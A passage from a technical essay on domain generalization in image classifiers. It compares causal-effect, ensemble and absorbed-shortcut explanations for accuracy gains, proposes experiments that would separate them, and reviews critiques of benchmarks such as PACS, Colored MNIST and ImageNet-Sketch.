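| One pass with the picture's own patches | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Averaged, a below 0.63 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Averaged, a above 0.63 | 90% | 50% | 10% |

If a is below 0.63, averaging lowers accuracy in the source and raises it in the other environments, much as in Colored MNIST. But the gain cannot come from estimating the causal effect. The label came before the picture, so changing the picture does not change the label, and P(waterbird|do(x)) is 0.5 for every picture.

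The labels in Colored MNIST and Waterbirds also existed before the colours or backgrounds were added, so changing the image would not change the label. For the ten-class Colored MNIST, a perfect estimate of P(Y|do(X)) would therefore give each digit its overall frequency, whatever the image, and be right about 10% of the time. If we instead defined the effect for an imagined annotator who labels the finished picture, there would again be no confounding to remove, because the annotator would read the digit and ignore the colour.

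The absorption explanation may fail if the second picture is just another member of the same category, as in Mao and colleagues' published algorithm. The best readout then uses that picture as independent evidence and leaves the whole background term in f(r), so a = 1 and averaging would not help. Whether absorption explains the gains therefore depends on which pairs the experiments actually used and what a small readout learns from them.

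### The same idea without a causal graph

Methods for removing known dataset biases use an absorbing branch deliberately. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, the designer first trains a "bias-only" model on the shortcut and freezes it. A main model then trains alongside it, with the two models' log-probabilities added together:

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

Here p and b are the label probabilities from the main and bias-only models. At test time, the designer uses only the main model. In the bird example, the frozen model would already supply 2.20·b, so the main model would get the lowest loss by learning 1.39·s and nothing about the background. Mao and colleagues' readout has no frozen model to fix the value of a.

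Clark and colleagues trained the small and large models together without specifying the shortcut. In one test, the background colour of an MNIST digit matched its label 90% of the time in training and was random in testing. Accuracy on random colours rose from 67.8% with ordinary training to 78.8% with joint training, and to 81.2% with their full method, which also pushed the models towards independence. Using a bias-only model that was given the colour raised it to 84.6%. Accuracy on images coloured as in training fell from 95.5% to 93.9% with the full method. Accuracy changed in the same directions in Mao and colleagues' results, but the two sets of digits are too different to compare the numbers.

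The benefit was smaller on photographs. For animals with the most misleading backgrounds, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.0%, compared with 87.7% for a method that used knowledge of the shortcut. Clark and colleagues also tuned their method on data with the same shift as the test set, though they kept one setting for all tasks. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) also uses no description of the shortcut, but it trains the weak model first and then freezes it, an order that failed when Clark and colleagues tried it.

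A main model can also overcorrect. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* describes a text task with three labels, in which one added word usually revealed the label and another showed when the first was random. In the random cases, the main model learned to cancel the bias-only model's contribution. Without the bias-only model, it then gave the label suggested by the first word a probability of 22.5%, when an unbiased model would have given it about 33%. Letting the network learn how much weight to give the bias-only model for each example raised the figure to 34.5%.

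### Experiments that separate the explanations

All of these mechanisms can raise accuracy, so the tests must also measure something else. The table summarises the results we should expect if each mechanism alone were responsible for the gain.

| Test | Causal effect | Ensemble | Absorbed shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with a known effect | Probabilities agree | No reason to agree | No reason to agree |
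| Replace second pictures with noise | Probabilities become wrong | Gain may remain | Much of the gain may remain |
| Train without an object-background association | No gain | Gain remains | No gain |
| Retrain on a source with another association | Same probabilities | Different probabilities | Different probabilities |

Simulated pictures make it possible to test a method against a known causal effect. A designer can render birds over water and land, generate site notes and use a program to simulate the annotators' labels. With the numbers from the worked adjustment, the true effect of a waterbird shape is 0.89, while the ordinary prediction is 0.98 over water and 0.80 over land. All three probabilities lead to the label "waterbird", so the designer has to compare the probabilities themselves rather than accuracy. It also helps to include a dataset in which the simulated annotators ignore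 the site notes and look only at the bird. The effect then equals the ordinary prediction, so if a method still changes the probabilities, the change doesn't come from removing confounding.

One test replaces the random training pictures given to the trained readout with noise, a single fixed picture or patches of the picture being classified. In the worked adjustment, a correct readout gives a waterbird shape a probability of 0.80 with a fixed land picture and 0.98 with a fixed water picture, so reaching 0.89 requires averaging over an equal mix of land and water pictures. If noise preserves the whole accuracy gain, the gain does not depend on averaging over P(x′). The equivalent test for Nguyen and colleagues' method averages predictions over flipped and slightly cropped copies of the picture instead of restyled copies. If accuracy improves as much, ensembling is enough to explain the result.

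The designer can vary the strength of the association by training the same network on sources where the background matches the object 50%, 70%, 90% and 99% of the time. At 50% there is no association to remove, so any remaining gain must come from the network, the augmentation or the ensemble. The test environments should vary too, as they do in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022), which uses Colored MNIST. When colour predicted the label in the same direction in every training environment, the methods tested did badly in an environment where the association was reversed. Adding a training environment with a reversed association brought their worst accuracy much closer to their typical accuracy.

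To test whether P(Y|do(X)) is invariant, the designer has to retrain the network separately on sources that differ only in how the pictures arise, then compare its probabilities for the same pictures. Running a fixed network on several targets does not test this, because it gives a picture the same output wherever the picture came from. The survey of blurred photographs would suit this test, since its two environments have the same causal effect but different ordinary predictions.

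The absorbing branch fails this test even when it predicts the right labels. In the coin-toss example with a = 0, a waterbird shape gets a probability of 0.77 after averaging if the source's match rate was 70%, but 0.64 if it was 90%. But a classifier that always outputs 0.5 passes, so the designer also needs the comparison with a known effect.

### Do the benchmarks contain the right kind of change?

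Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets, including PACS and the two-class Colored MNIST. They used the same search over settings for each algorithm and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. Carefully tuned ERM matched or beat methods designed for new environments, including IRM. On PACS, ERM reached 85.7% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier result they list. They used a ResNet-50, while most earlier work on PACS used the smaller ResNet-18, so part of the improvement comes from the larger network.

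Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared models that use all features with models that use only causal ones. They did this for 16 prediction tasks on tables of data, such as diagnosing diabetes or predicting income, and used published research to decide which features influence the outcome. In every task, the models with all the features were more accurate in new environments, and their accuracy dropped no more between environments than that of the causal models. Adding effects of the outcome, such as high blood pressure for diabetes, to the causal features also improved accuracy.

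Nastl and Hardt use tables, not photographs, and their data may be missing some true causes. They do not dispute the theory, but they think datasets like theirs are unlikely to meet its assumptions. In their simulations, causal features did best only after a strong shift.

ERM's success could also mean that the benchmarks are unsuitable. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) observe that models with higher source accuracy usually have higher target accuracy. If models were gaining source accuracy from shortcuts that fail in the target, this pattern should not hold. The paper derives conditions under which a change of environment exposes a model's use of shortcuts, and finds that most leading datasets show the pattern. Removing shortcuts can add little accuracy on such a dataset, so if a method that does this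 still scores higher, the gain probably has another cause.

Average accuracy can also hide the failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a gradient-based search to find meaningful groups of target pictures in which the pattern does not hold. Applying this to the two estimation methods would mean reporting accuracy for each combination of object and background, not only the average for all sketches or all paintings.

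Large pretrained models have made the older tests still harder to interpret. ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-Rendition tested new styles well when networks were trained on ImageNet's photographs. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) point out that datasets collected from the whole web cover many styles and may include the test environments. A model trained on millions of drawings can do well on sketches without any method for handling new environments. Mao and colleagues' best results, 38.3% on Rendition and 29.5% on Sketch, come from the earlier period, so any gap between them and a web-trained model's scores would mostly reflect differences in training data.

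More data has not removed the problem. Even CLIP became less accurate on unrelated backgrounds in Bersch and colleagues' 2026 tests. Olawale Salaudeen warns in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* against assuming that training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use. For a pretrained model in 2026, testing with controlled background changes is therefore more informative than testing on a new drawing style, because the tester knows what changed and can check each combination of object and background.

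For a particular application, a designer may learn more from a few labelled target pictures than from any benchmark. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, study this for linear regression. They train several candidate predictors on source data, each using a set of features that may be invariant, and use n labelled target examples to choose among them. If M is the number of candidates, a careful procedure can find the best one when its error in the target is lower than the others' by roughly

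log(M)/n

or more, provided there is plenty of source data and the inputs do not shift too much. Simple cross-validation may need a gap of order 1/√n. Ignoring constants and the logarithm, 400 target examples can reveal a gap of 0.0025 with the careful procedure but only 0.05 with cross-validation. When the gap is much smaller than log(M)/n, no procedure can reliably exploit it. Kostin and colleagues also prove that in linear causal models, large changes in the mechanisms lead to large gaps, so a few target labels are most useful for choosing a predictor when the environments differ strongly.
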